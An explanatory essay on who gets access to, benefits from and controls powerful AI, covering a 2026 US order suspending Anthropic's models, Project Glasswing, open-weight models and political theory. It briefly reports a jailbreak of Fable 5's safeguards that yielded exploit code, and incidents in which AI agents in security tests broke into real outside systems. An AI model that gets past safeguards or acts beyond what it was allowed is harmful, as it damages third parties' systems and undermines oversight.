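A person can use AI and still neither gain financially from it nor have a say in how it is run. Imagine a translator in Nairobi who works with a free chatbot every day. She translates faster, but many of her old clients now use the chatbot themselves, and her income halves. An American company decides whether the free version continues, what it refuses to translate and what happens to her text, and neither she nor the Kenyan parliament has a vote in these decisions. A retired teacher in Boston who has never opened a chatbot may be in the opposite position. He takes a medicine that AI helped to discover, his pension fund owns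 shares in AI companies, and he votes for the government that regulates them.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimates that about 16 per cent of the world's people used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the second half of 2025. Among people of working age, the share was 24.7 per cent in the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Six months earlier the shares were 22.9 and 13.1 per cent, so use grew in both groups but the gap widened.

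How much a country uses AI does not closely follow how much of the technology it controls. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, ranked 24th in Microsoft's list of countries by AI use, at about 28 per cent. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 per cent.

People in richer countries use AI much more. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person tends to have about 0.7 per cent higher use of Claude per person. At that rate, people in a country ten times as rich use Claude about five times as much. World Bank researchers estimated in 2025 that about 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with about 5 per cent in middle-income countries and less than 1 per cent in low-income ones.

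AI companies have not turned away most of the people who don't use AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries were online, against 94 per cent in high-income ones. A typical $20-a-month chatbot subscription would cost at least a fifth of the average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income. Free versions help people who have a phone and a connection. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek's free chatbot two to four times as much as people elsewhere. People without a phone or connection would benefit more from electricity and cheaper data than from any change in who owns the models.

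### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026, by contrast, a government deliberately cut people off. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models kept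 working, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. If that is right, the order did little to keep the ability to find such flaws from hackers.

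On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of companies and agencies, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, though the new filter also blocked a larger number of harmless requests.

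In the blog post *America Switched Off My AI* (2026), a paying customer in South Africa describes losing access to Fable 5. The customer had used the model earlier in the week, then opened it again to run a test and read that it was not available. The European Union won an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among companies that wanted to use the models to find and fix security flaws.

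The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026) reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. But the model had been public for only three days, so few can have depended on it much. They could go back to the older Claude models or switch to a competitor's.

The political reaction was much larger than the practical damage. Britain asked Washington for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's answer in the House of Lords that Britain was not a bystander, since its AI Security Institute had tested both models before release and the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI. But the institute's early access was not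 guaranteed. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released the next version in September without giving it to the institute first, although similar American bodies had received it.

The European Commission said that security measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). At that week's summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, President Macron of France warned that nobody would buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Prime Minister Modi of India, a guest at the summit, asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Prime Minister Carney of Canada compared the shutdown to the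 2008 financial crisis because so many institutions might come to rely on one provider.

India is Anthropic's second-largest market. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals there for a public AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, and calls to use open-source and Chinese models instead. The Free Press Journal reported that the government asked its policy institute, Niti Aayog, to look for gaps in the country's AI strategy.

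In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter says Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never really felt it. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, says cutting foreigners off may give Washington more leverage for a while but encourages its allies to find other suppliers.

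### What outside researchers cannot check

A scientist with a paid account can query a model but may still be unable to test its developer's claims about it. Suppose a company announces that removing pages about dangerous viruses from its training data made the model safer without making it worse at biology. Checking this properly requires training the model both with and without those pages and comparing the results. If one training run uses 50,000 chips for 90 days, a university laboratory with eight such chips would need about 1,500 years to repeat it.

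Universities can repeat much smaller experiments. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues worked out how to retrain Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on four chips in 18 days, where its makers had used 64 chips for three days. But a result about a small model may not hold for a model thousands of times larger, and only the companies that own the large models can test whether it does.

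Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, treats this as a human-rights problem. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of the sciences, but Marciniak argues that researchers may formally have this freedom but lack the means to investigate systems that increasingly affect public policy. He asks whether universities can still test companies' claims without depending on them. Free computing time from a cloud provider helps, but it may also steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider. Marciniak does not claim that scientists have a right to unlimited computing power, or that concentration by itself violates anyone's rights.

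How much outsiders can check depends on the claim. When OpenAI publishes a proof in a form that a computer can verify, anyone with a laptop can confirm that the proof is correct, but they can't tell how often the unreleased model that produced it failed. Researchers can check more when a model's weights are open, because they can examine them, but developers rarely publish all the training data.

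### When nobody needs your work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how most people could lose the benefits of AI without any coup or sudden takeover. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work.
2. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and states to use it instead.
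3. They then have less reason to keep people educated, healthy and content, and people have less money and fewer ways to insist.
4. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend some of the profit on lobbying against laws that would protect workers.

Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their labour. States have also needed their taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers to build schools and extend political rights.

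An example shows how the incentive could disappear. Suppose a government can spend 100 on schools and eventually collect 150 in extra taxes from better-paid workers, or spend 100 on a power station and collect 120. Even a government that cares only about revenue would build the schools. Now suppose AI does most jobs, so the schools bring in 20, while the power station, which supplies data centres, brings in 300. Ministers who care about children may still pay for the schools, but they no longer have a financial reason to.

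Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people because their rulers can live off exports. They expect AI to replace a company's staff from the bottom up. The company first stops hiring junior employees, then dismisses more experienced ones, and finally needs hardly anyone except its owners. If companies and governments get their income from AI, they will have little reason to invest in people.

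Drago and Laine mainly fear a small human elite that no longer needs everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the elite might lose control as well. An owner who insists on understanding every decision may lose to a competitor who lets AI decide, until AI systems make most of the important choices. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but influence an ever smaller part of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which AI businesses outbid people for land and energy and some people can no longer afford necessities.

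The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries, some from as early as 1800, and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did have that effect after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep the profits. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Oil is only a partial guide to AI, since even the richest oil state needs soldiers, doctors and builders.

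*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalls while AI still needs human help with most jobs, workers will keep much of their bargaining power.

### Cheap AI, shared income and human work

Cheaper AI brings real benefits, and some people argue that everyone will share in them, but it doesn't restore bargaining power, which comes from having something that others need. A farmer with a free adviser on her phone, or a patient who lives a day's walk from a doctor, could gain more from AI than a rich person who already has experts to call. Lower prices also help people who never use AI. But having a chatbot doesn't let the translator in Nairobi ask for higher pay, because her clients have it too. Marciniak observes that higher productivity can lead to better wages, lower prices or just larger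 profits, depending on competition, taxes and how well workers can negotiate.

Another reply is that governments can tax AI companies and share out the money. Most rich countries already pay large pensions to retired people, and politicians are usually afraid to cut them. Voting can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution would make citizens depend on the government for their income just when the government no longer depended on them for taxes.

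Alaska's experience partly supports both sides. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled the cut lawful. In 2018 voters elected a new governor who had promised larger dividends. People can rely on a state income only as far as they have power over the state. This is a much bigger problem for foreigners. Most of the profits from AI are made in the United States and China, so the translator in Nairobi would need the US Congress to send her a share, and she can't vote for its members.

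A third group of sceptics expects plenty of jobs to stay with people. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but people still pay to watch humans play. Many will probably also want a human nurse, priest or judge. Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines created new jobs. But they argue that those machines took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move to more complex ones, and that AI may learn the complex ones too.

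Economists add that people can find work even if AI is better at everything, because chips are limited and their owners will use them where AI's advantage is greatest. But that work may not pay a living wage. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2, and AI can do ten hours of a person's bookkeeping in that time. Nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than 20 cents an hour. If a robot using the same chip gardens only twice as fast as a person, and the robot costs almost nothing, gardeners can earn up to $1 an hour, which is still too little to live on. Wages would be higher if chips were scarcer, so the outcome depends partly on how fast factories can make chips.

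### A master who never interferes

Even people with good access to AI and a fair income may lack a say. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) helps explain why that might matter in itself, using the old example of a slave whose kind master never gives him an order. The slave does whatever he likes, so if freedom means that nobody interferes with you, he is free. Pettit finds that conclusion absurd.

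He proposes that people are free when nobody dominates them. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when someone can interfere at will, without having to consider the interests and opinions of those affected. The kind master dominates his slave even though he never interferes, because he could do so at will. A tax collector interferes with people but does not dominate them if he must follow laws that voters can change.

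A hypothetical company's AI runs in every hospital in the world. The AI works very well and costs almost nothing, and the company has never cut anyone off. But its contract allows it to close any account at any time for any reason, and no other system is nearly as good. The hospitals can use the AI and benefit from it, but does the company dominate them?

That depends on whether withdrawing a service counts as interference. A neighbour who stops lending me his car hasn't interfered with me. But Pettit thinks a refusal can sometimes be interference, and gives the example of a pharmacist who for no good reason refuses to sell someone an urgently needed medicine. A hospital that can no longer treat patients safely without the AI is more like the pharmacist's customer, while someone who uses the same AI to write limericks is more like me without the car. So on Pettit's account, the company dominates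 the hospitals, however well it treats them.

This domination could end even if the company kept its weights. A law might require the company to give notice and reasons, with a right of appeal to an independent court. An equally good rival would also help, because hospitals could switch to it.

Marciniak has a similar test for when a company's rules become a kind of private government. The risk is greatest when the service is important to people's lives, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get an effective review. In June 2026, foreign users of Fable 5 got few reasons for the decision and had little chance of a review. But the model had several close substitutes, and few of them can have come to depend on it after three days. A similar order in ten years might meet all four conditions.

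Other philosophers think that only actual interference takes away freedom. Thomas Hobbes mocked the Italian republic of Lucca in 1651 for writing "LIBERTAS" on its towers. He doubted that its citizens had more freedom from service to the state than people living under the sultan in Constantinople. The present-day philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer accept that somebody's power over you can reduce your freedom, but only to the extent that they are likely to use it. By their standard, the hospitals in the example have lost very little. If a shutdown would cost a hospital $10 million and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is about $100,000 a year, and the hospital may gain far more than that from the AI.

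Pettit answers that this view has the strange consequence that a slave could become freer by flattering his master, since flattery could make interference less likely. Similarly, a hospital director might stop criticising the company to keep its goodwill. Carter and Kramer can reply that she has lost some freedom, since she can't both criticise the company and keep the service. That reply works when the company would punish critics, but not when it never would and its customers keep quiet anyway.

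Suppose two companies are equally unlikely to cut anyone off, one because a treaty binds it and the other because its founder is a decent person. Pettit thinks only the second dominates its customers, while Carter and Kramer think both companies' customers are equally free. The two risks rarely stay equal, because founders die or sell their companies. Governments can also overrule founders, as Washington did when Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers. So even people who care only about actual interference have a reason to prefer legal limits to good intentions.

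Pettit's standard may be too strict, though. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that it makes freedom impossible, because any large enough group of citizens could join together and dominate the rest, whatever the law says. Pettit can answer that a group doesn't dominate anyone until it organises. But if so, freedom from domination is a matter of degree, and a company bound by law still has some power over its customers.

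### Countries without a frontier developer

Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council's Africa Center, writes that African governments learned about the June order from the news, like everyone else. She accepts that few institutions depended on the two models, but she is worried because African countries have little AI infrastructure of their own to fall back on or bargain with. Europe relies on American technology too, but it has a large market and can negotiate as a bloc.

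She compares the order to the American encryption controls of the 1990s, under which companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad. When the controls loosened, the European Union secured better terms for its members first, and African states benefited later from a settlement they had not helped to negotiate. She thinks turning to China would not solve the problem, because it would replace one foreign supplier with another that has its own political controls.

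Akinniyi, a commentator quoted in Nigeria's BusinessDay, wants cabinets and parliaments, not technology departments, to decide where citizens' data goes and whose laws apply to it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told *Fortune* that it is a question of democracy, and that no country should be able to use technology to dominate the others.

Most countries have little say in international talks either. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, while only the G7 countries belonged to all seven. Chatham House warns that the G7's talk of a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give some countries access to the most advanced models, will increase fears of a gap between those countries and the rest.

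Poorer countries can still influence what happens on their own land. Data centres need water and electricity, and people nearby may be worse off while users elsewhere get the service. Marciniak describes disputes over water in Santiago, Chile, where an environmental court ruled in 2024 that the assessment of a planned data centre had to consider the effects of climate change. Although the residents had no control over any AI model, the developer needed Chile's permission to build.

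## Is powerful AI safer in few hands or in many?

Hospitals, researchers and governments without access to the best AI have good reasons to want it. But wider access also lets more people misuse dangerous abilities, so some people think only a few careful organisations should hold the most capable models. Others fear those few organisations more than they fear misuse by the many.

### A black ball in the urn

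The best-known argument for restricting dangerous technology is in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are inventions that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. A government could ban nuclear physics, but expelled physics students would try to work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but would probably not have the political support until several cities had been destroyed.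 If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no authority can reliably settle global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

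Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He suggests that protecting against every kind of black ball would require worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government. A reader commenting on the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him as saying that the case for these measures is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely.

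An AI model that could guide almost anyone through making a pandemic virus would come close to a black ball. Keeping its weights on a few guarded servers would be a much milder precaution than watching everybody, and this is the strongest reason for leaving some models in few hands. That reason doesn't apply to another of Bostrom's black balls, a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, because a few powerful governments are the most likely to own one.

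### Ten holders and one mistake

If each of ten organisations independently has a 5 per cent chance of misusing a capability, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a hundred organisations, it is over 99 per cent.

Well-meaning holders can cause a similar problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who want to serve the common good and can each act alone, for example by publishing a risky discovery. Each person acts if they think it would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, one person who wrongly thinks it beneficial is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. One of their examples is the magazine that published the workings of the hydrogen bomb after four governments had kept them secret.

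In their model, people's errors follow a bell curve. If the harm from a step equals the typical error, one person acting alone will wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and over 80 per cent with ten. Bostrom and his co-authors advise people in this position to discuss the decision, defer to the group or demand stronger evidence than they would if only they could act.

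An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes the opposite view. The model assumes that people are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. If a profession or a government is systematically too cautious or self-interested, someone who defies it may be correcting its mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something good, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

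### Would fewer developers race less?

A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals can delay a release by three months for testing and still be first, but one that is only two weeks ahead can't. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in 2013 and found that adding competitors can increase the danger, because each is more tempted to skimp on precautions. Two developers can also watch each other more easily than twenty can.

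But two rivals are enough for a race. The Cold War had two main competitors, and the world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads during it. Only a developer far ahead of any rival would have no reason to hurry, and it would be close to the decisive advantage that makes people worry about concentration.

### What other holders can prevent

The 40 per cent figure counts attempts at misuse, and other holders may be able to stop some of them. Suppose there are ten holders, each with the same 5 per cent chance of attempting misuse, and the others block nine attempts out of ten. The chance that any attempt succeeds is then about 4.9 per cent, almost the same as the 5 per cent chance with a lone holder whom nobody can stop. If the others block only half of the attempts, the chance is about 22 per cent.

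For a pandemic virus, even half would be optimistic, because a laboratory with the same model can't recall the virus once it has been released. Defenders have a better chance against hackers, because they can use the same model to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The lone holder's misuse might also be much worse. A company that turned the only superhuman hacking model against its own government would meet little resistance, whereas one of ten companies with equally capable models would face opposition from the other nine.

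Outsiders can also examine a model more freely when many people hold it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, assessed it within about three weeks, and anyone else with enough chips could do the same. By contrast, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported in April that most European cyber agencies had had little contact with Anthropic about its new model.

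Another argument for many holders is that a single failure does less damage. In June, as Nolan reported, a single American order ended access to Anthropic's best models worldwide. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it. But this protection requires different models as well as different owners. If ten thousand companies build on the same open-weight model, they all share any hidden flaw in it, and its developer can't correct their copies.

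### Whose values?

If a small group controlled the most powerful AI, its moral opinions would matter far more than anyone else's, and its members might share the same blind spots. In 1688, when few Europeans saw anything wrong with slavery, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against it. A small group ruling at that time would probably have included no one who shared their view.

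If one person in 10,000 has noticed a serious moral mistake that everyone else is making, a group of 20 people chosen at random has a 0.2 per cent chance of including such a person. For a group of 500 the chance is about 5 per cent, and for 10,000 it is 63 per cent. A small ruling group would have a lower chance than a random group of the same size, since its members would probably be colleagues or allies. That person would help only if the others listened. People with different values can also bargain, each giving way on what matters less to them.

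Moral diversity also has drawbacks. People who disagree about basic values may fight, or fail to agree on anything while a danger grows. Some goals are incompatible, such as leaving a river wild and damming it, so no bargain will satisfy both sides. By the same arithmetic, a larger group is more likely to include a fanatic. If one person in 10,000 would use a superweapon, giving one to each of 10,000 people creates a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would use it.

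Sharing decisions can bring the benefits without this last danger, which comes from letting each person act alone. For example, a parliament's 500 members can vote on nuclear policy without each having a nuclear weapon. So the case for moral diversity supports giving many people a say over powerful AI more strongly than it supports giving each of them a copy.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a restricted release in 2026. On 7 April it announced that it would not sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and another in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million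 times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave it to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

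On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

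The government's export order interrupted this ten days later. Washington first relaxed the order by letting about 100 businesses and federal agencies have Mythos 5, according to Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*. In October Anthropic began taking applications instead of hand-picking users, and security teams can now request one of three levels of access. Biologists have a similar programme. By default, Anthropic keeps records of customers' activity on the current version for 30 days, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

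### What the restriction achieved

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports that the model had flagged 6,202 such flaws in open-source software, and reviewers had so far confirmed 1,094. Repairs were much slower. According to a longform.social article about Anthropic's update, the company estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. They often get about 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, so a count after six weeks makes the project look worse than it was.

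In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. British government tests that spring found an unusually large jump in hacking ability, which counts against his claim about Mythos. His objection to the withheld details is harder to answer. The programmer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, was more sympathetic and judged the restriction necessary (Willison, 2026).

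European politicians objected to being left out. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe couldn't claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see. The American government opposed wider access at that point, so either it or Anthropic could keep a European defender out, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one party can go ahead alone.

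Anthropic's test was at least related to the danger, since it was based on how many people an attack on an organisation would hurt. The June order used nationality instead. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out that the order shut out French and British defenders but did nothing about an American criminal, although the author thinks this was a by-product of export law.

Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within six to twelve months of June. The first rival came sooner, in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one hacking test, though Z.ai chose the comparison, and Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos lacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners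 two weeks with the model before releasing the weights to everyone.

In September an American developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. If so, the restriction gave defenders roughly five months. That time was useful, because they fixed some flaws that attackers could otherwise have found first. But keeping the model in few hands protected the public only until rivals caught up, and organisations outside the programme had the least time to prepare.

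### Chinese models in American companies

That comparison appears in a 20 November report by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives. The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says the investigators also asked whether American firms have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

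Many companies have chosen Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

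House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the spread of Chinese AI models to that of cheap Chinese telecoms equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen worry that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that anyone can strip out their safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also describe hacks of several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

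The bank attacks are evidence for keeping hacking abilities in few hands, though restricting only the best models would not have prevented them. The telecoms comparison is weaker because Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of data going to China, and Beijing can't switch the models off. Beijing could stop Airbnb from getting the next version. According to the report, it has considered such limits, and some new licences already make large users negotiate terms. So open weights give users much more independence than an online account does, but users still depend on whoever trains the next model.

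Both chairmen lead committees that look for threats, and the report has a classified annex that outsiders can't check. Even so, they want American developers to offer competitive open-weight models, and do not recommend closed models instead. Their main objection is to Chinese control. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they warned removing the Chinese models later would take years.

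### Break-ins by the careful few

The case for few hands depends on those few being careful. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

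These were accidents, and the developers eventually disclosed them. If the same thing happened to someone running an open-weight model at home, the public might never hear of it. More holders would also mean more misconfigured tests. But the incidents involved four of the best-funded developers within a few months, so a 5 per cent chance of serious error per holder may be too low an estimate even for a small group of holders. The incidents are a better argument for outside inspection of those who hold powerful models than for giving the models to everyone.

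### Three people with a stake in the answer

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that he feared a few companies or people would control AI. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also worried that people frightened of AI escaping human control would give up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this second worry as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants more regulation. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and would have to obey the same regulation. It keeps its best models closed and makes organisations register to use the ones most skilled at hacking. Six days before the interview, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills.

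Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models. He told a House committee in June 2023 that open AI lets universities, charities and policymakers counterbalance large private companies, and makes those companies more accountable. Hugging Face earns money from businesses that use open models, so it would lose a great deal if governments restricted those models. His point about accountability may still be right, but he made it when the best open models were far less capable of helping a hacker than they are now.

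Yoshua Bengio distrusts both leaving powerful AI to a few companies and making it available to everyone. In a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he supported open-source AI in general but argued against publishing the weights of future models that could cause a catastrophe. He doesn't want today's leading companies to control those models either, and in October 2026 he urged their employees who put safety first to resign. Bengio has no commercial model to sell, but he leads LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI. LawZero depends on donors who share his fears, and it could hire some of the people who resign.

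## How could access, benefits and control be shared?

The translator in Nairobi would gain in different ways from a cheaper subscription, a share of AI companies' profits and a vote on the rules those companies follow. Most proposals for sharing powerful AI would give her only one of these. Some would let more people use the best models, some would share the profits more widely, and others would stop one company or government from making all the decisions.

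### Selling whatever the company uses

Cotra suggests a law requiring AI companies to sell anyone access to any model they use internally. The aim is to stop a company from using a secret model to get far ahead of everyone else. In the earlier example, company A ended up thirty months of progress ahead of company B because its research sped up three months sooner. If B could have rented A's model from the first day, and had enough chips to use it as heavily, their research would have sped up at the same time and the gap would have stayed at three months.

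A legislature would have to pass the law, and outside inspectors would have to check which models a company's staff were using. The law would also need rules on price, since a company could otherwise comply while charging a million dollars an hour. And it would have to override developers' terms against building competing models, since B would want to build them.

The rule works worst for dangerous models. In April 2026 it would have forced Anthropic either to sell Claude Mythos Preview to anyone who could pay, including hackers, or to stop using it, even to find security flaws. An exception for dangerous models would solve that problem, but it would also exempt the models that would most help a company seize power.

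Cotra considered trying to keep several companies evenly matched, but worried that a tighter race would leave developers less time for safety work. Her own rule partly shares this drawback, because it would shrink the leader's lead.

### Public computers and open models

A government can buy chips and let researchers use them for free. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. OpenAI was using about 300 times as much computing power at the end of that year, and public computers on Isambard-AI's scale can't reproduce a frontier model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the legislature still has to fund its construction.

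Open development needs no new law, because a developer can decide on its own to publish a model. Writing for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena argues in *Openness in AI development* (2026) that openness can increase people's agency over AI and lead to long-term independence. His earlier *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano* (2026) is about LatamGPT, a language model made by and for Latin Americans. A region that builds its own model can choose which dialects and documents to train it on, which it can't do by subscribing to an American one. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that open-weight models let activists fight authoritarian rule. A dissident who runs a model on her own laptop doesn't send her questions to a company that the police could order to hand them over.

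The weakness is that users still depend on whoever trains the next version, as American companies using Chinese models do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans of the same dependence. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) is more favourable to adopting existing models, which saves money, but adds that access alone doesn't give people the knowledge to steer a model or replace it.

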